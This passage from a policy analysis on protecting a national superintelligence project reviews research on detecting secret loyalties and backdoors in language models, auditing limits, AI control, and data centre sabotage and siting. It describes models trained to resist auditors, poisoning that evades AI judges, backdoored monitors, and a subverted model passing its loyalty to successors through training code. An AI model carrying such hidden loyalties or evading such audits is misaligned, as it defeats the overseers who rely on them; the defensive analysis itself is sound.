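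Lamerton and Roger then tested whether auditors could discover the loyalty by questioning the models. Auditors who did not know the politician's name never found it, even when they knew which conditions activated it. Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) had said that such questioning could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. The result in May is evidence against that, at least for a loyalty this narrow.

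When the auditors did know the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17% of answers. Lamerton and Roger call this rate low, but a national project already knows which state is most likely to have tampered with its model, so it can ask about that state repeatedly. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one of 50 answers exposed it. However, the rate fell to between 0 and 3% in models whose poisoned examples were mixed with much more ordinary data. A careful rival could also train the model to favour a policy that helped the rival without ever naming it.

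### What auditors can find

Auditors can learn more if they can look inside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for Microsoft that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of models with backdoors to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it continue the text 510 times with different settings. It then collects phrases that recur and tries each in front of ordinary questions. A phrase is probably a trigger if it makes the model ignore the question, makes the answer unusually predictable, and moves the answer far from the normal one.

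*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning has changed the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) uses only the model's answers, feeding them back as new questions until one happens to trigger the backdoor.

In the broadest test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator examined 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

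| Test | What the auditor could use | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, backdoors with a fixed reply | The weights | 36 of 41 models | None in 13 clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Changes in the weights | Every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects | 2 of 6 clean models, or none after a correction |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Answers only | A trigger in 2.2% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts |
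| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic version | Conversation | 35.5% of investigations | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Conversation, plus many automatically written texts for the model to complete | 58% of investigations | Not measured |
| Lamerton and Roger, politician unknown | Answers only | None | None after checking by hand |
| Lamerton and Roger, politician known | Answers only | 0 to 17% of answers, depending on the technique | None after checking by hand |

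Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. Finding no false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with a true rate as high as one in five. The two false alarms from the method that examines weight changes came from models trained with smaller adjustments at each step than usual. The correction fixed that, but a national project will keep changing how it trains its models, and each change could make a detector calibrated on the old method unreliable. In Sheshadri and colleagues' test, every model had something hidden in it, so the investigator never had to decide whether a model was clean.

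Detection depends even more on the kind of backdoor. Microsoft's scanner works best when a fixed phrase produces a fixed reply, though it also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor triggered by a topic, Harry Potter, rather than a phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, only one was related to Harry Potter.

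A rival can also train the model to resist auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behaviour through documents describing it, and others through example conversations. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on the first group. On the second group, the tool's advantage largely disappeared when the models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A competent intelligence service would use example conversations. Tools that looked inside the models helped this investigator less than the best prompting methods did.

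Developers can also monitor the model's internal activity while it works and raise an alarm when a trigger appears. Anthropic built simple detectors for the models from *Sleeper Agents* that, without information about the trigger, scored a triggering prompt above a harmless one over 99% of the time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested harder backdoors. Two standard detectors did well on a simple trigger but little better than chance on a more complex one, while a new method remained nearly perfect. Such alarms are worth installing, but they detect a backdoor only when its trigger appears, which could be during a war.

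Access to the training data makes secret alteration much easier to detect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a contest in which several teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Several succeeded, mostly by examining samples of its training data, and the team without that data failed. Lamerton and Roger also had an AI monitor rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, seven conversations received the worst rating, and five of those were poisoned. The monitor therefore gave its worst rating to fewer than half of the roughly 12 poisoned conversations expected in the sample, but finding even one would justify an investigation.

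More sophisticated poisoning might go undetected. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples got past an AI judge that had been given an exact description of the attack. On the published evidence, auditors with the weights and the training data can usually find a simple backdoor in a small model, but they have not shown that they could rule out a subtle loyalty in a superintelligence. The project should therefore put more effort into preventing secret changes than into searching for them afterwards.

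### A procedure for protecting the model

Forethought distinguishes three levels of protection. At the lowest level, a developer only audits the finished model. At the second, it also prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for another version. At the highest, it keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data as well. Forethought suspects that the leading companies are at the lowest level, where an intruder could deploy a different model in place of the audited one.

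The project should close that gap first, because it can do so with ordinary cryptography. It computes a hash of the approved weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. Several officials sign the hash, and the machines that run the model regularly recompute it and stop if the result does not match the signed one. The model's standing instructions need the same protection, since a few added words could trigger a backdoor. The signature proves only that the file is the one the officials approved, so it does not reveal whether a rival subverted the model before they signed.

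The weights change at every step of training, so there is no fixed file to compare. In principle, an independent team could repeat part of the training and check that it gets the same weights. But training does not normally give exactly the same result twice, and Banerjee and Aarne say that making it repeatable needs more research. Storage is another obstacle, because saving a two-terabyte model at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Saving every thousandth step would take 200 terabytes, and the team could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches between saved steps. However, a rival that changed only one stretch would have a good chance of escaping the check.

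Banerjee and Aarne want the project to record where and when it collected each training document, which model wrote any synthetic text, and every change that anyone made to the collection. It should keep these records on storage that nobody can overwrite. The training code needs a similar history. If auditors later find a backdoor, they can use these records to trace it to its source and identify other models that learned from the same material. But a document's origin does not show whether it is harmful, so the records would not reveal that a page from a respected public website had been poisoned.

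At least two people should approve every change to the data, the code, the filters and the model in use. The NSA introduced a similar rule for sensitive data and high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The rule stops a lone spy from making an unauthorised change. It is much less effective against a change that looks harmless to both approvers, and nobody can read trillions of words of training text before approving them. Senior executives pose a particular risk because they can often override controls and explain away unusual requests. The rule must apply to them too, or a project leader could subvert the model for private ends.

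The people who audit the model should not be the people who trained it, and they should keep some of their methods secret. Otherwise an insider could keep testing a poisoned model against the audit until it passed. Banerjee and Aarne would also divide the data filters among several teams, and occasionally add known poison in secret to check that the filters still catch it. But dividing the work this way means that few people will understand the whole filtering system, and those who do will have a lot of power over it. Separate teams will also miss the same kinds of poison if they all use the same published detection methods.

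Finally, the project should limit what a model may do until there is good evidence that the model is sound. It can run the model in isolation, give it narrow tasks, record everything it does, and require a person to approve any action with serious consequences. This approach, called AI control, is useful even if auditors have found nothing wrong, but it requires reviewers to recognise harmful answers. They may recognise a harmful request to open a network connection, but probably not a harmful weapon design that only a superintelligence could have produced. Forethought adds that an attacker could use a password to take over the AI systems monitoring the model if they have the same backdoor.

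These limits also conflict with the reason for building the system. A government that wants a decisive advantage will want to use the model quickly and widely, and a close race will make every delay seem dangerous. Before the model is ready, the project should decide which tasks the model may perform at each level of evidence, and who can refuse permission.

### When AI writes the training code

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a subverted model can have insider access at every stage of building the next model. It also produces code faster than people can review it. Two engineers may still sign every change, but their approval means little if they sign thousands of lines an hour without reading them.

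Forethought considers secret loyalties potentially catastrophic once AI roughly matches human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model that did most of the research could tamper with its successor's training to give it the same loyalty, and this could repeat until every system in the project served the rival. If the loyalty depended on a password, an insider would have to show it to only a few copies of the model, which could then pass it to the others they worked with. A model with its own aims could use the same methods without a foreign state's involvement.

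An attacker might be able to alter the model without touching its code. In an effect called subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes training data unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on that data acquires the trait. Someone reading the data would see nothing wrong. The effect works only if both models derive from the same original, so the project should be most suspicious of text written by a model closely related to the one it is training. To identify that text, it needs a record of which model wrote each piece of training data.

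The project can use a model from another developer to review the code. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that governments buy from several developers, because a rival that has subverted one model may not have subverted the others. This protects less against poisoned public documents, because several developers may have collected the same ones.

Every new generation also gives auditors another chance to find an inherited loyalty. If each audit had an independent 50% chance of success, a loyalty would get past five audits only about 3% of the time. But auditors who use the same tools tend to miss the same things, and later models may be better at hiding a loyalty. The most important audit is therefore the one before the project first lets a model write training code without close review. People can still read most of the code at that stage, and the model has not yet had a chance to influence its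 successors.

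## Choosing sites and hardware that can withstand sabotage

The defences against theft and secret alteration depend on keeping the model in a specially built, closely guarded site. A rival that can't get into that site may still be able to disable it. Harris and Harris argue that disabling the site would also undo the protection against theft.

### How sabotage leads to theft

If a rival wrecks the power supply of the project's only SL5 site, the project will still have a copy of the weights elsewhere, but nowhere secure to run them. It can either stop work until engineers repair the site, which lets the rival catch up, or move the weights to an ordinary data centre that wasn't built to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Harris and Harris conclude that a state in a race can't protect its weights from theft without also protecting its data centre from destruction.

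If sabotage disables a project's secure site, the project can leave the weights locked up until the site is repaired. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how long repairs take and how far behind the rival is. If the rival is nine months behind, a six-month repair leaves the project three months ahead, while a year-long repair leaves it three months behind. With a lead of between three months and a year, most projects would be under strong pressure to move the weights to a less secure site. A second secure site would avoid this choice, but the project would have to build it before the attack.

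Harris and Harris make an exception for states that are not racing, a point they credit to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The United States and China might each want only to stop the other from building superintelligence, perhaps because neither thinks it could control one. In that case, an attack would interrupt work on the model without destroying the model itself, since a backup of the weights is fairly easy to keep safe. The owner would also have no reason to rush the weights into a less secure building.

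In practice the exception is narrow. It applies only if each government believes the other has stopped racing, and a government that suspects its rival is still racing will feel the same pressure as one that knows. A project should therefore decide in advance whether it would ever move the weights to a weaker site and who could approve the move, because people will judge this badly in the week after an attack.

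### A cheap attack and a cheap fix

The best-known claim in *America's Superintelligence Project* is a former special forces operator's estimate that a strike on a data centre worth about $2 billion would cost under $20,000. Elsewhere, Harris and Harris put the cost at $20,000 to $30,000. The site's head of security guessed that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris estimate that fixing the vulnerability would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000, the fix would add 0.015% to the cost of the building.

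These figures are two people's estimates about one building, and outside engineers can't check them because the public version omits the method. The operator assumed that the attacker already had the necessary parts, and the price presumably excludes planning and getting people into position. One operator also said that simple additions would block the cheapest versions, which implies that costlier ones would still work.

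Even at $2 million, an attack would cost a thousandth as much as the building, and any hostile state could afford it. The fix is cheap enough that a project should buy it even if it thinks the danger is exaggerated.

The brothers told Perrigo that somebody had actually attacked one component of an AI data centre, and that the attack would have shut the whole facility for months if it had succeeded. They gave no name, place or date.

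Harris and Harris want people who have carried out sabotage for a state to look for weaknesses in the design before anything is built. The project would then build small prototypes, starting with a single GPU or a group of eight, and have the same people attack them before it builds at full size. Harris and Harris accept that no site can be impenetrable, but they want only a large attack to be able to succeed, so large that the victim could tell who was responsible, because a state can't threaten to retaliate against an unknown attacker.

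### What the attacks of 2026 showed

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases water from the firefighting caused further damage (Fortune, 2026).

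AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of data centres kept apart so that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites simultaneously. In April, disruption to a second zone in Bahrain took that whole region offline.

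That spring, AWS expected repairs to take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover any data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The company has not said when either region will be fully working again.

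*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers restarted in other AWS regions, using backups or data they could still copy. A superintelligence project could save its weights in the same way, but if it had only one SL5 site, it would have no equally secure place to move them.

Six months without full recovery fits the security chief's estimate, but repairs in the Gulf are a poor guide to repairs in peacetime because the war continued and Iran reportedly hit the Bahrain site again. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reported that Iranian state media claimed cruise missiles had "destroyed" the site. A project on home soil with priority access to scarce parts would probably recover faster. But it could not count on money to solve the problem, since Amazon had not fully recovered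 despite planning to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

Other states have now attacked data centres too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in October, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) calls such attacks a new front in war. Designers should now treat missiles and drones as an ordinary wartime risk, whether or not a rival believes in superintelligence.

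The Gulf losses are a strong reason to keep a copy of the weights away from the main site, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen. The project can reduce that risk by encrypting the backup and storing it somewhere with no network and no chips that could run it. Several officials in different places should each hold part of the key, so that someone who stole the drive couldn't read the file.

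### Chips, controllers and transformers

A saboteur can also attack the equipment before it arrives or prevent its delivery. Harris and Harris examined the supply chain in early 2025, and the production figures below date from then.

Making a GPU takes two main stages. Fabrication etches the circuits onto a silicon wafer, and packaging joins the resulting chips to memory and power. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC already had a fabrication plant in Arizona that could process about 20,000 wafers a month, though at the time it was mostly making iPhone chips. If 80% were usable and each held 60 chips, the plant could make 11.5 million H100s a year, enough to supply a site with two million in about two months.

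Packaging was the tighter limit. TSMC could package about 11 million H100s a year, but almost entirely in Taiwan, where a Chinese invasion or blockade would cut off the supply. A new packaging plant in Arizona should be finished in 2028, with only about a tenth of TSMC's planned capacity for that year. However, Intel could already package roughly 3.6 million H100s a year, much of that in North America. If Intel packaged nothing else, it could package two million in about seven months. The American AI industry as a whole could not manage without Taiwan, but a single project with first claim on domestic plants probably could, if it also secured enough memory chips, some of which come from South Korea.

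The easiest protection is to buy the GPUs early, because a blockade can't stop installed chips from running. Harris and Harris thought the United States probably already had enough GPUs if superintelligence came within about two years.

Each server board also carries a baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors temperature, voltage and memory errors. It works even when the server is off and can read the low-level software that starts the machine, so anyone who controlled these chips could compromise the whole server. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, reportedly makes 70% of them. Harris and Harris found them in every one of Nvidia's DGX servers. On the newer Blackwell systems the controller is a separate module, which makes it one of the easier parts to replace. Harris and Harris want the government to guarantee purchases of a simple American version that outsiders can inspect.

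The power equipment is harder to replace. Harris and Harris write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese parts that a saboteur could use as a backdoor. They also say such backdoors have already been found in Chinese-made transformers, but their public evidence is a news report. There is better evidence for a shortage of parts. Data centre operators told Harris and Harris that some components have no supplier outside China and that many parts had waiting lists of several years. China could extend a shutdown by delivering replacements late, and the delay would look like an ordinary shortage.

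Besides buying early, a project has three main ways to protect its supplies, of which inspection is the cheapest and quickest. At eight GPUs to a server, a site with two million GPUs has about 250,000 server boards. If a rival had altered one board in a hundred, taking apart 300 boards chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the rival had altered only 25 boards, the chance would be about 3%. Random inspection therefore works fairly well against sabotage, which requires disabling many boards, but poorly against espionage, for which a few may be enough. The project should inspect every power transformer, because transformers are few and essential.

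Even that works only if the inspectors can recognise tampering. Harris and Harris say that screening is not enough against a state that controls large parts of the supply chain.

If the project buys hardware from several suppliers, one bad supplier can disable only some of the machines, and a late delivery does less harm. But this costs more, because different parts have to be made to work together. Each extra supplier also gives spies another way into the project.

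Domestic production offers the most protection but takes the longest. A former intelligence official said the only guaranteed defence was to control everything from the mine to final assembly. No project that hopes to finish this decade could do that for every part. The project would do better to produce the controllers and the electronics that monitor and operate the transformers at home, and to buy spares of everything with a long waiting list. It should order the spares while China still has no particular reason to delay them, and store them in a different place from the equipment they would replace.

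### One site or several

Extra sites help against sabotage, but every site that holds the weights gives a thief another chance to steal them. The table uses invented numbers to show the trade-off. Each site has a 20% chance of a long shutdown from sabotage, and each site holding the weights has a 10% chance of having them stolen.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every site | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
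| One site | 20% | 10% |
| Two sites, both holding the weights | 4% | 19% |
| One main site and an empty secure reserve | 4% | About 12% |

The reserve gives nearly all the benefit of a second site with little extra risk of theft, because the weights go there only if the main site is lost. These figures assume that attacks on the two sites succeed or fail independently. The Gulf strikes cast doubt on that assumption, since a state able to hit one AWS site could hit several on the same day. The reserve should be far from the main site, with its own power supply and different equipment, so that an attack planned for one would not work on the other.

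Duplicating the main site would also be expensive. The first gigawatt of the UAE's planned AI campus costs $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At that rate, a duplicate of a three- to five-gigawatt site would cost $90 billion to $150 billion. A one-gigawatt reserve would be more realistic, and would let the project continue at a fifth to a third of full capacity. Until it was needed, the reserve could run experiments on smaller models, so long as its staff and visitors met the same standards as those at the main site.

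Splitting one training run between two sites, however, raises the risk of a shutdown, because the loss of either site could stop the run. With the same invented odds, the chance rises from 20% to 36%. Intelligence specialists also told Harris and Harris that the links between sites would be too vulnerable, even on private fibre-optic cables. The brothers suspect that RSA, a widely used encryption method, is already broken or soon will be, which would let a spy read the traffic, though they say they have no private information about this. Staff could carry secret keys between the sites by hand to avoid relying on RSA, but a saboteur could still cut the cable.

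### Remote sites, cities and allied states

Harris and Harris recommend undeveloped land in the middle of the United States. Strangers stand out there, fewer civilians would die in an attack, and a spy would have fewer town records from which to learn the site's layout. However, specialists may not want to move there, and repair crews have further to travel. Specialists' reluctance matters less than it would for a company, because the strictest secrecy rules might require staff to live on site anyway.

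A site far from cities is still at risk if it is next to another target. The first part of the UAE campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. A drone that only landed near the AWS site in Bahrain still damaged it. Much of Russia's data center capacity, by contrast, is around Moscow and St Petersburg, areas increasingly exposed to Ukrainian drones, as Antoniuk (2026) notes in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*.

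Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that UAE officials were revising the design of the five-gigawatt campus, and four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering adding air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling, and putting some buildings underground. They might store the most sensitive data inside mountains. Reuters could not find out what this would cost or how long it would take. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was proceeding as planned.

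Putting servers underground helps protect them, but some of the equipment that powers and cools them usually has to stay outside. Some Russian operators have started by better protecting their outdoor equipment. This costs much less than building underground and would be a sensible first step for any project.

Gulf states became attractive hosts because they had money, were keen to build, and had long presented themselves as safe havens. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. But the war showed that a host within range of a hostile neighbour can become a target because it is allied with the project's owner. Commercial plans have also stalled. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus but had signed no lease by September, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

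The host government could also seize the site. There appears to be no public case of a government seizing a leading AI data centre from a foreign owner, but governments claim such powers. In August 2026 Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the Russian state temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it. An allied host could use a similar law, and an attack on the site would give it a plausible reason. In the UAE a takeover might be hard to notice, because the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, already controls G42.

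A host country controls the site's electricity, water and roads, so it could demand access to the model by threatening to cut them off, without sending soldiers. If the weights were stored there, it would gain a working system and the chips to run it. A way to disable the chips remotely would reduce this danger, but the owner would have to trust it to work in a building the host controlled.

The weights of a national project should therefore stay inside the country. Allied sites are still useful for commercial models whose loss would be expensive but not disastrous. A country without enough electricity at home would have to build abroad and accept the host country as a partner in the project, whatever the contract said.

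### A project that cannot hide

Everyone Harris and Harris consulted, from intelligence officers to energy specialists, agreed that a superintelligence project could not hide its electricity use. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the UAE campus, at full size, could draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Keeping a site's location secret doesn't help much either. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the campus's first site, whose location was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near an air base.

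The owner may still be able to pass the building off as a commercial data centre. Unusual shielding, air defences and a guarded perimeter would make an observer suspicious, though more commercial sites may have some of these after the attacks of 2026.

A rival will probably have years to prepare between the start of construction and the first training run. Harris and Harris report that a new gas power plant of several hundred megawatts takes five to seven years to build in the United States. Energy specialists thought this could fall to just over two years if the government removed delays in permits and supplies. The data centre itself can take well over a year. Converting an existing one would be quicker, but several teams studying the idea have provisionally concluded that a converted site can't be made secure enough. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that the industry could end up with dozens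 of sites that are "essentially stranded assets".

During those years the rival can speed up its own work, delay deliveries of parts and look for weaknesses in the building. The project should order transformers and other items with long delivery times before it announces anything, guard the site from the first day of construction, and bring in the model weights only after a team of experienced saboteurs has tried and failed to disable the site.

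A government could also build secure data centres before deciding whether to have a project. This would save at least two years if the government later went ahead, and Harris and Harris point out that companies would have a use for the capacity even if AI stopped improving. But a rival watching the construction would not know that the decision was still open, and might begin racing in response.

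## Choosing who owns the project, and whether to have one or several

Once a government has found a secure site, it must decide who will train and run the model there. The owner hires the staff and pays the guards, and the number of owners determines how many places hold something worth stealing.

A state has four main options. It can leave the work to competing private laboratories and impose security rules on them. It can form a partnership in which companies build the system while the government supervises and protects it. It can merge the leading laboratories into one national project. Or it can build the system jointly with allied states.

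| Form | Theft | Subversion | Speed | Abuse of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing laboratories under security rules | A thief can pick the weakest laboratory | Other companies' models remain for comparison | Fast, but companies split the chips and repeat each other's work | Executives have great power, but competitors limit it |
| Public-private partnership | The state pays for protection, but commercial products stay exposed | State auditors can check the company's work | Close to private speed if officials stay out of daily work | State and company can check each other, or collude |
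| One merged national project | One perimeter, with every secret inside it | No other domestic system to fall back on | Pooled chips, but a slow merger and more bureaucracy | A few people control the only system |
| Joint project of allied states | Every partner's staff are possible spies | More independent auditors, but more insiders | Slow to negotiate | One government can block another |

Nobody has measured these effects, and the table assumes that each form works reasonably well.

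### The case for a single project

A rival that wants a copy of the best model can try every laboratory that has one. Suppose three laboratories are equally advanced and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one succeeds. A merged project with the same defences would have a 20% chance of losing its weights.

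The merged project would also be a more tempting target. A leading state can mount only a handful of top-priority operations a year, and it could aim them all at the merged project. Even so, merging would reduce the overall risk of theft unless the extra attention pushed the merged project's risk of theft above 49%.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson also expect a single project to give attackers fewer ways in. That benefit shrinks if the merger keeps all the staff. If three companies combine their teams of 1,000, a spy still has 3,000 people to try to recruit, and each of them can now learn all three companies' methods unless the project compartmentalizes its work.

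Government involvement would also bring in counterintelligence officers. Harris and Harris point out that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, while China's agencies do so freely, so China may know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does. But a partnership could give American agencies the access they need by contract, so this argument supports involving the government but not necessarily merging the laboratories.

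A merger would also remove the pressure on each company to neglect security in order to keep up with its American competitors, because only the lead over China would matter. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) adds that a single project could set one threshold for halting dangerous work without the risk that the least careful company would gain by ignoring it.

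A law could achieve much of this without a merger. If every company had to accept the same delay, none would lose its place to another. But inspectors would have to catch any company that cheated, which would be harder with several companies than with one.

### The case against

A merger makes subversion more damaging. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of subverting any one system. If three laboratories build their systems independently, the rival has a 27% chance of subverting at least one, but only a 0.1% chance of subverting all three. The government could use an uncompromised system to check or replace a suspect one. With a single system, there is a 10% chance that the government has no uncompromised system to use.

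This calculation overstates the advantage of separate laboratories, because one set of poisoned documents or altered chips could affect all of them. Officials might also not know which system was sound.

With a single project, a blackmailer, a foreign agent or an ambitious official also has only one organisation to capture. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but calls the overall answer very unclear. It would rather improve either arrangement than campaign for a merger.

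China would also notice a merger. Hadshar and Davidson explain that faster American progress could reduce racing by widening the lead, or could prompt China to speed up its own work. China seems more likely to speed up while it is less than a year behind, because a gap that small is still worth trying to close.

The merger might not even speed up American progress. Pooling the chips of three equal companies would give the project three times as many as any one company had. But the staff would have to combine different software and ways of working, and officials would add procedures of their own. If the lead is nine months, a reorganisation that held up research for six would reduce it more than most security measures would.

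The government might not need to nationalise the companies to get a single project. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies accept national defence contracts and to direct the supply of scarce materials and services. By claiming most of the computing power, the government could in effect stop anyone else from training a leading model. Lawyers dispute whether it could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

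The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted several parallel "moonshots". Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* argues that the country could afford them because AGI depends on more than hardware. That is hard to believe if each project needs its own full-size site, given what the UAE's campus costs.

The memo also proposes a large computing cluster on a military base, where permits come quickly and military engineers can help with construction. A general would lead it and the president's AI czar would oversee it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme that backed several companies' Covid-19 vaccines. SCSP left the question of nationalisation to the new administration.

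A base could also offer some of the benefits of both a single project and several. Two or three developers could work in separate buildings behind the same perimeter and share guards and counterintelligence officers, while the government would still have independently trained models to compare. However, one missile attack could hit all the developers, so they would need a reserve site elsewhere.

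### A partnership supervised by the Energy Department

Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies which part of the government should own a project. They concluded that if one department had to oversee it, that would probably be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure, security and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would support it.

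Most of the specialists the brothers consulted, including some inside the government, thought the department would do a poor job of running the project day to day. AI research changes quickly and needs fast decisions about people and money. The brothers would therefore leave the research to the companies. The department would supervise at a high level and closely monitor only security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

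An overseer who stays out of the daily work may see only what the company chooses to show. Harris and Harris repeatedly heard that some laboratories carefully filter what they tell the government. They want officials to be able to speak to technical researchers, including whistleblowers, without going through executives or policy staff. That would help, but the department would also need inspectors with their own access to the building and its records.

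Money is another reason to involve companies. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. They think a superintelligence project would cost significantly more than that each year. Congress probably wouldn't pay for all of it until something alarming happened, and by then it might be too late to build the project securely.

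Under Harris and Harris's plan, private investors would keep paying to make the AI more capable, in return for profits from any model the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, because investors have little reason to. Congress would provide this money without a yearly expiry date, so that a budget dispute could not freeze it.

If the project sells its models, rivals can distill them, a problem the plan does not address. Selling only older or weaker models would reduce this risk, but investors would earn less and would push the project to sell newer ones. Before anyone invests, the government should decide which models the project may sell and who can refuse a sale.

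Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make a fully government-controlled project safer, without taking a position on whether to have one. Hastings-Woodhouse announces four priorities but describes only three: continually assessing how hard it is to control AI smarter than humans, keeping the option of abandoning the race, and planning from the start for what happens after success.

Seven safety features follow from these:

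- rules for passing warnings up to the leaders
- procedures for pausing work
- a board with binding authority
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates the risks
- a division that tracks rivals and prepares for diplomatic crises
- a programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- limits on how far AI may automate the research

Most of these would also suit a partnership. The division that tracks rivals would prepare plans for specific emergencies, including theft of the weights, threatened military action and an attempt by insiders to seize power. These plans matter more in a merged project because no other domestic laboratory could continue the work if it failed.

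A safety measure can create a security problem. For example, Hastings-Woodhouse would ideally let even junior technical staff halt a training run, because they may be the first to notice a danger. A foreign agent could use the same power to sabotage the project, so any pause beyond a set limit would need approval from more senior people. If that limit were an hour, one false alarm would delay training by an hour, but a group of agents could still stop it repeatedly.

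### Sharing a project with allies

Allied states can supply things the United States lacks, including Taiwan's chip packaging, South Korea's memory chips, and the machines the Dutch company ASML makes to print the finest circuits. Allies could also limit abuse of power. If the most dangerous uses needed two governments' approval, a leader who took control of one could not order them alone.

A joint project gives spies more ways to get in. Klaus Fuchs reached Los Alamos because American officials accepted Britain's assurance about him. If each of five partners had an independent 5% chance of sending a spy, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. A joint project should therefore vet everyone by the same procedure, whatever assurances their governments give.

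The partners would also have to agree on where to keep the weights. A copy in every country would multiply the chances of theft, but a single copy would leave the other partners dependent on the host. Those partners could use the model remotely, over a connection too slow for copying the weights, but the host could still cut them off. A partner that paid for a fifth of the project might therefore want control over something the host needed, such as a supply of chips.

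Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* comes out tentatively in favour of an international project and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of its work on the subject as unfinished and part of a line of research that it does not plan to continue. Negotiations could easily outlast a lead of less than a year. Allies could begin with something smaller, such as common security rules and shared counterintelligence, and decide later whether to build the system together. (A project that included China would be a form of arms control and would raise different problems.)

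### What the United States has in December 2026

The United States still relies on competing laboratories, and its main rules for them are voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, told agencies including the Treasury and the NSA to design a framework under which companies could disclose their models to the government. The deadline was 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

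The order does not require companies to submit anything. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says it also rules out mandatory licensing or advance approval. Fortune (2026) reported that the government has only 30 days to review a model, less than some in the industry had expected. In May, Trump declined to sign an earlier version, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China and everyone else.

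The closest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the energy secretary to set up and run a computing platform for science and security, using the supercomputers at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Running the platform gives the department a larger role than Harris and Harris recommended.

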